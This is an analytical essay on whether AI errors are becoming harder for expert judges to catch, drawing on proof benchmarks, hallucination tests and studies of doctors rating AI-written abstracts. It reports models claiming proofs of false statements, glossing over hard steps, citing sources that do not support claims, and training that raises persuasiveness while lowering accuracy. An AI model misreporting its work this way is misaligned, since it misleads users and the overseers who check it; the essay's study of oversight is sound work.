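GPT-5.4 wrote nearly perfect olympiad proofs but claimed to prove 62% of the false statements it was given. The false statements came from research papers and were harder to assess than olympiad problems, so the model may often have been unable to tell that they were false. But it could have passed by admitting that it had no proof. GPT-5.5 had little room to improve on the olympiad problems, and it handled nearly twice as many false statements correctly. The false-statement test counts only whether a model claimed to have a proof, so it doesn't measure how convincing the false proofs were.

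### Research problems and expert referees

Olympiad problems are short, and the people who set them know that a neat solution exists. To test models on more realistic work, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions from their own research in *First Proof* (February 2026). The answers had never appeared online. They invited anyone to try the questions but did not grade the attempts, so there is no reliable count of correct proofs.

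In the second round, a formal test, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026, *First Proof Second Batch*) ran four AI systems on ten new problems and recruited 30 mathematicians to referee the 39 resulting solutions. At least two experts in the field read each solution without knowing which system had written it. They had to rate any correct, comprehensible proof "minor revisions" or better, however poor its exposition or citations, so passing depended on the mathematics.

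Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. One of these solutions, to a problem in the theory of random processes, used a new approach that impressed the referees. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports the results of one of the four systems, a program that calls publicly available models. The program passed on six problems, and the referees rejected its proofs for two others. A single query to GPT-5.5 Pro passed on four of the nine problems in that comparison.

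The referees also reported that errors often occurred where the solutions passed quickly over the hardest steps, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or citing papers that did not contain the claimed result. The solutions often worked through routine steps in meticulous detail, which makes a flawed proof hard to catch by spot checks. A reader who checks five of a proof's 20 steps at random will miss a single bad step three times out of four, and the steps she does check will make the proof look careful. To find the flaw, she has to know which step is difficult, and knowing that requires much of the expertise needed to write the proof.

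In the third round, held in October 2026, the organisers scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a wrong proof could score below zero for correctness, while a blank or a result presented as partial scored 0. If a right proof earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, submitting a proof raises the expected score only when the proof is more likely right than wrong. The scoring therefore penalises the confident failures that were so common in 2025.

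*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports how many of ten problems each system solved with at most minor errors. ProofCouncil solved nine, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Siege three and Humanize none. Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, declined to answer five problems, so three of the five proofs it submitted were correct. Astra submitted at most ten proofs, so at least 70% of them were correct. Declining spared the referees some wrong proofs, but the proofs Siege submitted were still less reliable than Astra's.

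ProofCouncil, the system that did best, wrote nine correct proofs but received full marks for exposition on only four submissions, so at least five of its correct proofs fell short in presentation.

### Where checking takes longer

Testing a research idea may take weeks of experiments, whereas a referee can test a proof by reading it. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each spend more than 100 hours carrying out an idea proposed by either an expert or a language model. Reviewers who read only the proposals had preferred the model's ideas. When reviewers saw the finished projects, without knowing who had proposed them, scores for the model's ideas fell more than scores for the experts' ideas, which removed the model's advantage. The reviewers of the proposals were also experts, but they had no experimental results to judge by.

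Factual claims with references fall between these cases, because a reader can quickly find out whether a source exists but has to read it to see whether it supports the claim. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes Halluhard, a set of 950 questions about law, medicine, research and programming, each with two follow-up questions. For Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, web search had these effects on the research questions:

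| Type of error | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| The cited source does not exist | 38.6% | 7% |
| The source does not support the claim | 83.9% | 29.5% |

Web search made both invented sources and unsupported claims much rarer, but invented sources, which are easier to detect, fell by a larger proportion. If every claim with an invented source also counts as unsupported, a reader who checked only whether the sources existed would have caught 46% of the unsupported claims when the model had no web search (38.6 out of 83.9), but only 24% when it did (7 out of 29.5).

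### Doctors as judges

Expert training does not guarantee that a judge will notice a false claim. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) surveyed 20 physicians in emergency medicine and trauma surgery at four German hospitals. Each read four medical abstracts written by GPT-5 Thinking. Half of the abstracts were accurate, and half made deliberately false claims with plausible explanations. The doctors said they would act on 31 of the 40 accurate abstracts they read and on 23 of the 40 false ones, a false positive rate of 58%.

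The doctors were 1.35 times as likely to act on an accurate abstract as on a false one, but with so few ratings the uncertainty range (0.98 to 1.85) includes 1, which would mean no difference. If 5% of the abstracts a doctor reads are false, these rates imply that 3.8% of the abstracts she would act on are false. Nearly all her protection would then come from how few false abstracts she reads, and very little from her judgment.

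The doctors gave higher ratings for accuracy, precision and structure to the abstracts they would act on. Yesil concludes that their decisions depended entirely on how persuasive an abstract felt, but this is too strong, because the same doctors supplied the ratings and the decisions, and a doctor who already believes an abstract may rate everything about it more highly. Still, the true and false abstracts received almost the same average score for structure (3.23 and 3.20), so structure gave the doctors no useful information about which claims were true.

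Training in AI use does not remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. The physicians diagnosed six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, but the researchers had inserted serious errors into one group's suggestions. That group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Because the other group received error-free suggestions, the trial doesn't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice.

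Neither study compared successive models, and in both, researchers introduced the errors deliberately. The studies show that doctors can be poor judges of current text, but not whether doctors are getting better or worse at spotting the mistakes that models make on their own.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their factual claims less accurate. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, but differences in post-training could matter more than size.

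### Knowledge, rewards or judges

There are three plausible explanations for the improvement in mathematics. Models may have improved at a general capability that both convincing and correct answers depend on. Training on verifiable rewards may have made them right more often. Or better judges may have removed more errors, either during training or before anyone saw the result.

A shared capability should also help in fields where answers are slow to check, and some evidence suggests it does. The Decoder reports that the average hallucination rate on Halluhard fell from 72% for GPT-5 to 54% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Even the crowd workers in the imitation experiments preferred copies built on larger base models, which were also more accurate.

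But the results from MathArena are hard to explain with a single capability. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were only 4 percentage points apart on final-answer problems but 48 points apart on olympiad proofs. The olympiad has only six problems, and according to *Beyond Benchmarks*, competitions this small can't reliably rank models, though 48 points is a large difference. The gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on false statements also suggests that admitting failure to prove something is partly separate from the ability to write a proof.

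Verifiable rewards help explain why final answers improved before proofs. An automatic check can compare the number at the end of a solution with a known answer, but it can't assess the argument that led there. Petrov and colleagues found traces of this kind of training in the 2025 proofs. On a problem that asked for all the integers with a certain property, QwQ correctly worked out that every even number had it, then gave only 2 as its boxed answer.

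Rewards for final answers are a weaker explanation for the better proofs of 2026. To reward a proof written in ordinary language, a developer needs a grader that can recognise a good one, so better graders may have helped to produce better proofs. Proofs in Lean, a formal language, don't need such a grader because a program can check every step. In May 2026, however, GPT-5.5 could prove only 17% of the research-level statements in another MathArena test in Lean, and some of those statements may take thousands of lines of code to prove.

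ProofCouncil's results suggest that correctness can rise without new training, since the system only calls existing models. But it beat a single query to GPT-5.5 Pro by only two problems, and that advantage could have come from making more attempts or from checking them better. The evidence therefore suggests that a shared capability isn't the whole explanation, but it can't separate the effect of verifiable rewards from that of better judges, because a good grader can both supply the reward during training and filter the output afterwards.

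The evidence also does not show whether newer models' errors are individually more convincing. Suppose an older model makes 100 errors, of which 80 are obvious and 20 subtle. If readers accept 10% of the obvious errors and 90% of the subtle ones, they accept 26 in total. Suppose a newer model avoids 75 of the obvious errors but none of the subtle ones. Readers then accept an average of 18.5 of the remaining 25, so the false positive rate, the share of errors that readers accept, rises from 26% to 74%. The rate rises even though no individual error has become harder to spot and readers accept fewer errors overall.

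Researchers could avoid this complication by comparing successive models only on problems that both got wrong, as Wen's team did for one model before and after RLHF. They would also have to keep the judges and time limits the same. The First Proof rounds can't provide such a comparison because each round used new problems.
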